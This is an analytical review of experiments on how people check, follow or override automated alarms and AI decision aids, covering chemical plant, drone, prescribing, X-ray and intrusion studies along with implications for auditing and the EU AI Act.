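The rule treats every check as a separate decision with the same cost. In practice, students might fit the first few checks into idle moments, while later ones take time away from orders. The cost per check would then rise with the number of checks, which matters because students with 90% alarms had many more alarms to deal with (72 per 100 containers, compared with 42).

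The share of alarms that students checked doesn't show how many checks they made. At a PPV of 0.1, meaning 10% of alarms were correct, checking 80% of alarms means about 34 checks. At a PPV of 0.9, students checked less than half of their alarms, but that could still mean as many as 35 checks. The two groups may therefore have checked almost the same number of alarms. If checks of green lights are included, the students at a PPV of 0.9 may have made more checks overall.

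The students with a PPV of 0.3 checked at least 39 red lights and about 21 green ones, which shows that people were willing to make about 60 checks. Suppose the students with 90% alarms had the same limit of 60 and started with their 28 green lights, which were less reliable than their red ones. They would have had 32 checks left for 72 red lights, enough for 44% of them. Students with 10% alarms could have checked every alarm without coming near the limit.

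Rationing of this kind could produce a large difference without any bias, though nobody has shown that students did it.

### A drone task with expensive checks

For the University of Michigan doctoral dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) tested how people's checking changes with practice. Schuler uses the same rule for when to check and credits it to Yang.

In the experiment, 125 students played drone operators for 100 trials of ten seconds each. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, which earned up to ten points per trial. They also had to report whether a person was hidden in any of four images, which earned up to five points. The images were on a separate display, so students had to stop watching the circle to look at them. An automated aid announced "threat" or "no threat" at the start of each trial, and students could follow it, go against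 it or look at the images, which were always accurate.

Schuler assigned 25 students to each of five PPVs. As in Berlin, the base rate determined the PPV, but the number of alarms varied less, from 44 to 60 per 100 trials. Students had to learn how accurate the aid was from feedback after every trial.

Schuler compared tracking scores on trials with and without a check, and estimated that each check lowered the score by 3.97 points. Students lost at most five points for a wrong decision about a threat, so even at a PPV of 0.5 a check could save only 2.5 points on average. By the rule, students should never have checked. They should have ignored every alarm in the three groups with PPVs below 0.5, followed every alarm in the other two, and accepted every all-clear.

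The estimate of 3.97 points lost per check is probably too high. Students tracked better and checked less as they practised, so the trials without checks include more of the later ones, when tracking was better. In the group with the worst alarms, tracking scores rose by 42 points from the first 25 trials to the last 25. Even at 3.97 points per check, the decline in checking can explain only about 12 of those points. Students who tracked well may also have been less inclined to check. Still, the true loss per check would have to be below 0.9 points for checking to be worthwhile at a PPV of 0.18, and below about 1.7 at 0.33 or 0.67.

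The table gives the average share of alarms that students handled in each way, in the first and last 25 trials:

| PPV | Checked | Followed without checking | Ignored without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 66% → 59% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% |
| 0.33 | 63% → 54% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% |
| 0.46 | 85% → 65% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% |
| 0.57 | 65% → 40% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% |
| 0.67 | 65% → 44% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% |

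Students' behaviour mostly moved towards the optimum. Those with the worst alarms learned to ignore more of them, and those with the best alarms learned to follow more. The exception was the group with a PPV of 0.46, which followed more alarms over time although ignoring them was slightly better. This group also checked 81% of its all-clears at the start, far more than any other group except the one with a PPV of 0.67, which checked 66%. The 0.46 group may just have contained many cautious people.

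Students in every group were still checking between 40% and 65% of their alarms at the end, although under the rule they should have checked none. This is better evidence of over-checking than the Berlin experiments, because each check had a much higher cost. But students over-checked both good and bad alarms, so a general preference for checking does not explain why people would treat the two differently.

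Schuler also found that the two groups with the worst alarms earned the highest total scores, and suggests that better strategies may be part of the reason. A simpler explanation, which Schuler acknowledges, is that students lost points for every second they took to report a threat, and these two groups had the fewest threats to report.

### Whether the asymmetry survived practice

The alarms with PPVs of 0.33 and 0.67 allow a fair comparison because, for both, the better unchecked response has a one-in-three chance of error. In the first 25 trials, students checked them about equally often, 63% and 65% of the time. In the last 25, they checked 54% of the alarms with a PPV of 0.33 and 44% of those with a PPV of 0.67. Commission bias would produce a gap in this direction, but individual students varied so much that a difference of ten percentage points between two groups of 25 could easily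 be due to chance. Schuler did not test this pair separately.

The unchecked responses are more revealing, because students chose the better one more often when it was to follow the alarm than when it was to ignore it. In the last 25 trials, students with a PPV of 0.67, who did better to follow, followed 54% of alarms without checking. Students with a PPV of 0.33, who did better to ignore, ignored only 28% without checking. The figures at the start were 34% and 5%, so the gap hardly changed. At the end, students with the worse alarms still followed 18% of them without checking, although two in three were false.

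Some of the early difference probably came from ignorance, since students who had just started had no reason to suspect that most "threat" alarms were false. But by the last quarter, students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.33 had received feedback on roughly 36 alarms, about 24 of them false.

Practice also changed behaviour differently at the two ends of the range. At a PPV of 0.67, checks fell by 21 percentage points and students followed those alarms instead. At a PPV of 0.18, checks fell by seven points, while unchecked following fell by 20 and ignoring rose by 28. Students in the 0.18 group mainly learned to ignore alarms they would previously have followed. They reduced their checking less than the 0.67 group did, even though ignoring their alarms carried an 18% risk of being wrong and following alarms in the 0.67 group carried a 33% risk.

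Students varied widely around these averages. With practice, some almost stopped checking, while others still checked almost every alarm. At a PPV of 0.18, six of the 25 students ignored at least 90% of their alarms by the end, and ten checked at least 90%. At a PPV of 0.67, seven followed at least 90% and another seven checked at least 90%.

Schuler's students, unlike those in Berlin, saw their results on both tasks after every trial. If the asymmetry came only from not knowing how much a check hurts performance on the other task, this feedback should have shrunk it, but it didn't. However, the students had only 100 trials to learn from, and none of the alarms were as accurate as 90%, the level at which the Berlin students had most clearly stopped checking.

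### Checking rates across studies

Schuler also combined results from earlier studies in which people did another task while using an automated aid. A search of 20,485 records found 22 suitable studies, but only three had usable data on checks of alarms and only two on checks of all-clears.

In these few studies, the share of alarms that people checked fell by about five percentage points for every ten-point rise in the PPV (a slope of −0.52), and the share of all-clears they checked fell by nine points for every ten-point rise in the NPV (a slope of −0.90). The difference between the slopes was not quite significant (p = 0.08), so it is only weak evidence that people adjust their checking more to the accuracy of all-clears than to that of alarms, as Manzey and colleagues suspected.

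The slope for alarms fits the asymmetry. If checking followed an inverted U and the data covered both halves evenly, a straight line fitted to the results would be roughly flat. But a straight line can't show whether checking levels off at low PPVs or keeps rising. Schuler concludes that people use raw data appropriately, because they check more when the aid is less accurate. By the checking rule, checking more as accuracy falls is appropriate only down to a PPV of about 0.5. Below that, alarms become easier to dismiss, so a sensible person would check them less.

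This support is also not independent, because the Berlin experiments meet Schuler's criteria and probably supplied much of the data on checking. Schuler describes the 2010 chapter by Gérard and Manzey as a study of a simulated chemical plant with two blocks, PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9 and NPVs from 0.98 to 0.41. Experiment 2 has the same design, which makes it more likely that the two publications share participants. Schuler kept only one version of results that researchers had published twice, but this works only where the overlap is recognizable.

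### Telling people which cue to doubt

If people waste checks because they misjudge the aid, accurate information about it should help. Schuler reanalysed data that Du and colleagues had collected from 60 students who did the same drone task with two aids. One aid was right 74% of the time overall, but its alarms were much less trustworthy than its all-clears, with a PPV of 0.54 and an NPV of 0.92. The researchers told each student about the aid in one of three ways. In the second half of the trials with this aid, the students behaved as follows:

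| What students knew about the aid | Alarms checked | All-clears checked | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 49% | 265 |
| PPV and NPV | 74% | 14% | 278 |
| Rates of hits and correct rejections | 65% | 64% | 256 |

Students who knew the predictive values checked the doubtful alarms and mostly did not check the all-clears. The others divided their checks between the two cues. Hit rates helped little, presumably because the students did not know the base rate.

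The same data show that people can check accurate alarms less even when there are fewer of them. The other aid had a PPV of 0.78 and raised 18 alarms in 50 trials, compared with 24 for the worse one. Yet students checked only 35% to 47% of its alarms in the second half. So the number of alarms can't be the only reason people check accurate alarms less. However, this comparison can't test for commission bias because it does not match the risk of error.

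In a further experiment with 78 students, Schuler gave one group the predictive values, another the same information as frequencies, and a third no information. Alarms and all-clears were about equally accurate this time (a PPV of 0.67 and an NPV of 0.75), so the information gave students little reason to check one cue more than the other. The information had no significant effect on how often they checked alarms or on their total scores, although students who had it seemed to settle into their habits a little sooner.

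### Alarms that express doubt

Predictive values describe a system's alarms as a group, but a likelihood alarm system also distinguishes between individual alarms. It has at least two thresholds, so it can give a red alarm when a problem is very likely and a yellow or amber warning when one is only possible.

The systems that Wiczorek and colleagues compared in the chemical plant simulation show how this could save checks. Their ordinary alarm and their four-level system both responded to the same 68 containers in every 100, but the four-level system sorted them into three colours. Their students could not check anything. If they could, with the penalties of experiment 2 and a cost of 1.15 points per check, the best responses would be:

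| System | Cue | Number of cues | PPV | Expected loss without a check | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Red | 68 | 0.43 | 1.72 | Check |
| Four-level | Red | 16 | 0.88 | 0.48 | Follow |
| Four-level | Amber | 18 | 0.50 | 2.00 | Check |
| Four-level | Yellow | 34 | 0.18 | 0.72 | Ignore |

Someone with the ordinary alarm should make 68 checks, and someone with the four-level system only 18. The expected total loss from checks and errors is 78 points with the ordinary alarm and 53 with the four-level system. The four-level system loses this advantage if each check deducts 0.4 points, because every cue in the table is then worth checking.

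Wiczorek and Manzey tested ordinary alarms and likelihood alarms, which give graded alerts, with and without access to raw data. Access improved students' decisions about alerts with both kinds of alarm, but lowered their performance on the other task only with ordinary alarms. Students did best when they had both likelihood alarms and raw data. This would be expected if the graded alerts helped students save their checks for the cases that needed them.

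Results from people who had no raw data to check support the same conclusion. Wiczorek and colleagues report that students in that line of research followed 99% of red alarms, which had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.88, but only 31% of warnings, which had a PPV of 0.29. The likelihood system led students to ignore more alerts in total than an ordinary alarm did, but mostly ones they were right to ignore.

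The extra levels may matter less than where the designer sets the threshold. In the comparison of three systems, students with the four-level system followed all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 18 amber warnings, but they treated yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest these students may have reduced the four levels to two. If so, an ordinary alarm that stayed silent until a problem was fairly likely might have worked equally well. The graded systems reduced unnecessary interventions, but the researchers found no reduction in misses.

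The benefit of likelihood alarms seems to depend on how hard it is to check, though not in the way the rule predicts. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made raw data harder to access and found no advantage of likelihood alarms over ordinary ones. Changing the proportions of the different alerts didn't affect performance either. Under the rule, sorting alerts should become more useful as checking gets harder, at least until checking is too hard to be worthwhile. One possible reason for the result is that students kept checking warnings they should have ignored, but there may also have been a benefit that the study didn't detect.

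Likelihood alarms could be a good way to test for commission bias. Wiczorek and Manzey argue that people may not count a false warning as an error by the system, because a warning only indicates that there might be a problem. Someone who ignores a yellow light marked "potentially too high" therefore hardly contradicts it. An experimenter could give two groups a yellow light with the same PPV of 0.18, the same penalties and the same raw data, but mark it "too high" for one group and "potentially too high" for the other. If people check mainly to avoid contradicting the light, the "potentially too high" group should check less. If people check only when it is worthwhile, the wording should make no difference once they know how often the light is right.

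## Professionals and AI decision aids

The evidence for the asymmetry comes from students who used simple simulated aids for an hour or two. Many researchers have studied how pilots, doctors and security staff use automated advice, but they have mostly counted wrong decisions without recording whether people checked the raw data first. A doctor who follows a wrong alert may have skipped the check or misread the result. Studies that log checks can distinguish these cases. To show the asymmetry, they would also have to include cues that people do better to contradict, and contradicting those cues would have to carry the same risk of error as following the others.

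### Why people follow wrong advice

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 88 engineering students a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and offered to repair it. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each showed a reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough for most faults. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

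The aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, and then a wrong one. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected this last diagnosis, and the researchers asked which readings the student had looked at and what they had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened every one but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, report the same 88 students, so theirs is not a second finding.)

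Three of the four students who looked without taking anything in remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which they would have seen if the aid had been right, but the flow was much lower. Poor memory could explain this, but only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had similar trouble remembering. That comparison is a little unfair, because a reading that overturns a diagnosis is easier to remember than one that seems to confirm it.

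These four students would look careful in any log of checks. Their case shows that opening the raw data, which is what the chemical plant experiments counted, does not guarantee that someone uses them.

The spacecraft students also checked a reliable aid much more than one might expect from the chemical plant, where students with 90% alarms checked less than half of them. In the two groups that used the aid longest, students opened 92% and 97% of the necessary readings before confirming its correct diagnoses. They had only about five faults every half hour, and Reichenbach and colleagues had warned them to cross-check every diagnosis. When cues are rare and the job requires checks, people may check nearly everything, leaving little asymmetry between following and contradicting a cue. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group had an aid that was usually wrong.

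### Medication alerts

The closest thing to a test outside the usual simulations comes from prescribing. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed how 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree prescribed drugs for fictional patients. The students had no other patients competing for their attention, as they would in a clinic.

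Each patient's list included one drug dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios, the prescribing software correctly warned about it. In others, the software missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alert about a harmless one. In a third set, the alerts were switched off. The researchers told students that alerts could be wrong and that they should trust the built-in drug reference over the software. A log recorded which reference entries the students opened.

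The published percentages give the following counts. (Some students may have left out the dangerous drug before any alert appeared, so the number who followed a correct alert could be slightly too high.)

| Alert | Student's decision | Cases | Opened the reference entry for that drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Followed | 147 | 51 (35%) |
| False | Overrode | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| Correct | Followed | 220 | 98 (45%) |
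| Correct | Overrode | 20 | 8 (40%) |

Students had checked 75% of the false alerts they overrode and only 35% of those they followed. This difference is consistent with the asymmetry, but checks would be more common among overridden alerts even if nobody minded contradicting the software. Students who had planned to follow an alert would override it if they opened the reference and discovered it was false.

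The gap disappeared for correct alerts, where the reference agreed with the software. We would expect this if the gap for false alerts came from what students read, but it doesn't rule out commission bias. A student who leaned towards overriding a correct alert, checked the reference and then changed their mind would count as having followed the alert. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask each student which way they leaned before letting them open the reference.

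The cases in which students did not open the reference are more suggestive. They followed the alert in 218 of these 250 cases, although 116 of those alerts were false. Commission bias could explain this, but so could fear of overriding a correct alert, which could seriously harm a real patient, while following a false one usually just leaves out a drug. The students also didn't know how many alerts would be false, and may reasonably have expected most to be right.

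*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 59% and incorrect alerts increased them by 87%. These figures show that wrong alerts do harm, but because they measure only final errors, they cannot distinguish students who never opened the reference from those who opened it and misunderstood it.

Students did both. They followed 51 of the 111 false alerts for which they had opened the relevant entry, a much worse record than the spacecraft students had. One reason may be that a single gauge reading is enough to show that a diagnosis is wrong, whereas recognizing a false drug alert requires confirming that the reference entry doesn't contain the warning, which is hard to do in a hurry. Students who followed false alerts also spent less of their time on the reference (24%) than those who didn't (30%).

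In the same experiment, students without alert software opened the entry for the dangerous drug in 47% of scenarios. When the software was running but gave no warning about that drug, they opened the entry in only 15% of scenarios and prescribed the drug in 77%, compared with 47% without the software. They seem to have treated the lack of a warning as an all-clear, although the false alert about another drug may have drawn some of their checks away. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on AI that screens prescriptions, raises the same concern about systems that suppress low-risk alerts, because pharmacists may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that a prescription is correct.

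### X-ray screening

Airport screeners are the best example of trained professionals in this literature, but they have no button for checking the raw data, because the X-ray image is always in front of them. They can look at it more or less carefully, and researchers can only infer how carefully from the screeners' decisions and response times.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners during their normal working hours and analysed the results of 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 images of bags, with up to 15 seconds for each. Simulated detection software drew a red frame around suspected explosives. It framed 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms, so its positive predictive value (PPV) was 0.6. In one group, the wrong alarms all appeared on harmless bags. In another,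 they all appeared on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. The third group had a mixture of both.

Screeners detected 90% to 93% of the bombs. Since the software framed only 75%, they must have found at least about 60% of the bombs it missed, so they did not stop searching when it framed nothing. But 12% of the bags contained bombs, a much higher share than any airport would see, and trained screeners find bombs fairly easy to recognize.

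The screeners also recognized many of the wrong alarms, but those who had wrong alarms on bags with guns and knives missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some of them stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm's red frame. If so, a screener can correctly reject an alarm and still miss a knife, and a simple tally of followed and contradicted cues would count that as a success.

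Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested subway screening with 18 graduate students, none of them screeners. The software was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each level, and everyone had nine seconds per image. Zhou measured sensitivity, a score for how well someone separates dangerous bags from harmless ones. When the software gave a simple "danger" or "safe" message, students' sensitivity was higher than the software's alone by about 70% at the lowest accuracy level, 41% at the middle level and 11% at the highest.

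With a four-level likelihood alarm, the students who had the most accurate software scored 1.87, while the software alone scored 2.56. They would have matched it by following every cue, so they must have contradicted it too often. People are evidently willing to overrule a good aid once they have looked at the raw data. This is compatible with commission bias, which concerns what people do before they look, but six students are too few to conclude much from.

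The students with 70% accurate software said in interviews that they felt compelled to check every "safe" image carefully. In Zhou's design, 84% of those "safe" messages were expected to be correct, compared with half of the "danger" messages. The students' unease fits the idea that people demand more accuracy from an all-clear than from an alarm. However, Zhou did not measure how much they actually checked.

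### Intrusion alerts

Security analysts may face the least reliable alarms of anyone, since as many as 99% of intrusion alerts can be false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared two lower false alarm rates. University volunteers judged 50 alerts about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. They could escalate an alert to a senior analyst or dismiss it, and could open a guide with travel times and other hints at any point. The share of false alerts was 50% for 25 people and 86% for 26 people (PPVs of 0.5 and 0.14).

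Both groups escalated most of the real threats, with medians of 83% and 86%. Of the alerts they escalated, a median of 80% were real in the first group but only 33% in the second. This difference mostly reflects the lower base rate of real threats in the second group, though the paper treats it as a loss of accuracy. The group averages imply that the first group escalated about 7 of its 25 false alerts (28%) and the second about 10 of its 43 (23%). Overall, 75% of the first group's decisions and 76% of the second's were correct.

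The difference in time is harder to dismiss. People spent 15.6 seconds per alert when half were false and 21.4 seconds when 86% were. If checking peaked at a PPV of 0.5, they should have spent less time at 0.14, so this result resembles the heavy checking of bad alarms in the chemical plant. But false alerts may just take longer to judge. If everyone had spent about 8 seconds on a real threat and 24 on a false alert, the averages would be close to these even if both groups behaved the same way. The paper doesn't report how often people opened the guide, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

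### Pilots, radiologists and recruiters

Professionals sometimes follow wrong advice in large numbers. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early cockpit simulation in which an electronic checklist directed pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a paper checklist.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch describe another study, by Sarter and Schroeder, of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid only showed where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse with either aid than with none, and worst with the one that recommended an action. A more explicit instruction may be harder to contradict, but it also saves the pilot more thinking, and the errors alone don't show which mattered.

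The evidence on medical AI has the same limitation. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The patients then received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The acceptance rate does not measure how long clinicians studied the trace, if at all, before accepting a reading.

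*Check the box!*, a study of an AI tool for selecting job applicants, recorded checking by logging time, clicks and pages visited. The results show how hard checking is to measure. On one level of the applicant data, people warned about system errors clicked slightly more than the control group (33 times against 28) but spent only about half as long there (121 seconds against 234). They spent longer on the detail pages (74 seconds against 48), and individuals varied enormously. These figures compare groups given different instructions, so they can't show whether people check more before rejecting a recommendation than before accepting one.

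None of these studies isolates the asymmetry between checking before contradicting a cue and checking before following it. The medication study comes closest, but it did not record what people intended to do before they checked, and neither it nor the AI studies matched the risk of following with the risk of contradicting. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found that few studies in the wider automation bias literature reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control condition.

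A test with radiologists would be quite feasible. Each radiologist would see the AI's cue and a first image, say which way they leaned, and then decide whether to open further images. One group would be told, correctly, that its cues were right 90% of the time, and the other that its cues were right 10% of the time. Tools that write text or code would be harder to study, because reading the output and checking it are partly the same activity. Researchers could instead log separate checking steps, such as opening a cited document or running a test.

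The result may be different with AI. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake avoid its advice even when it outperforms human judgment. Such people might reject an AI's output without checking it. Whether people check before rejecting the output probably depends on the tool and on what they have seen it get wrong.

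### Auditing the cues people follow

If the laboratory pattern holds for professionals, they are least likely to catch wrong alarms from a system that is usually right, because they check those alarms least. To find these errors, an organization has to examine the cues its staff followed. Reviewing only the overrides would miss them, although overrides are fewer and easier to identify.

In the medication experiment, students overrode 100 alerts and were wrong about 20 of them. An auditor who looked only at overrides would find those 20 errors but miss all 147 cases in which students followed a false alert. The auditor might even conclude that students should follow alerts more often.

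False alerts were unusually common in that experiment, and the balance between the two kinds of error changes as a system improves. Suppose that 95% of 1,000 alerts are correct and that people follow false alerts and override correct ones at the same rates as the students did. They would make about 79 errors in 97 overrides and about 32 errors in 903 followed alerts. Reviewing an override would then be far more likely to uncover an error than reviewing a followed alert, so audits should include both. But a random sample of 100 followed alerts would contain only three or four errors, so an organization that needs a precise error rate for followed alerts will have to take a large sample.

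Auditors who skip cases where the log shows a check would miss some errors. Students had looked up the drug in 51 of the 147 cases where they followed a false alert. In the spacecraft study, five of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it. Having someone judge the case without seeing the cue would be better than relying on the log.

Airport software inserts images of prohibited items into the X-rays of real bags, which raises the share of bags with a target to about 2% to 4% and shows whether screeners are finding them. An organization could insert wrong alarms and wrong all-clears in the same way, as long as it intercepted the result before anyone acted on it. It could then count exactly how many its staff had followed.

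Wrong cues may also be useful in training. In the spacecraft experiment, half the students received one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. The first group's trust gradually recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but they still checked almost everything. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only eleven errors in total. The longest session lasted about two hours, so the experiment does not show how often professionals would need a reminder.

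Simply prompting people to check seems less promising. Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that add friction so that users must reflect before accepting a recommendation. However, Lyell and colleagues note that most attempts to reduce automation bias, including prompts to verify, have had little effect. Adding friction to every cue would also take time that people could spend on the doubtful ones.

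### Taking the decision away from the operator

Based on their chemical plant experiments, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek suggested automating the response to alarms when operators can't check them and more than half are correct. At a PPV of 0.7, a machine that followed every alarm would have been right 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for the students who followed some alarms and ignored others.

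The threshold of 0.5 is correct only if both errors are equally bad. It falls to 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, and could rise to 0.9 if an unnecessary intervention is the worse error, as it might be when the response is to shut down a power station. The PPV also changes with the base rate, so a rule that made sense last year may be wrong after a plant replaces its faulty equipment. An operator may also have information that the PPV doesn't include, such as knowing that a technician is working on the sensor.

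Automation can also leave people less able to take over. In another experiment, with 56 students, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that only those who had used the most highly automated aid had trouble returning to manual control. An earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite, apparently because users of an aid that would act unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses. But those users had a fixed period in which to veto, so they may have been under less time pressure than the others.

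Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek recommended binding instructions on how to respond to alarms in settings where a miss would be serious. Huegli and colleagues recommend a similar rule for airports. Screeners would send every bag with an explosives alarm to a second search, even if they think the alarm is false. Screeners would still inspect the image for guns, knives and any bombs the software had missed.

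This rule removes the option of dismissing a real alarm, but almost all of the second searches would find nothing because real bombs are so rare. With the software in the experiment, about 7 in 100 harmless bags would need one. Huegli and colleagues think airports could manage this without extra staff once newer scanners bring the figure down to 5 or fewer. The rule is also relatively mild because the second search is itself a check and uses better raw data than the first. An instruction to evacuate a building or stop a reactor at every alarm would be much harder to defend at a PPV of 0.1.

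Requiring people to check rather than act avoids needless interventions but can't ensure that they pay attention. Students in the spacecraft study were told to cross-check every diagnosis, and some did so without noticing what the readings showed.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias, and can disregard or override that output. The article does not address the opposite problem of staff who spend their day checking false alarms.

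These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Providers may not achieve much with a written warning alone. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that alerts could be wrong but still followed 65% of the false ones.
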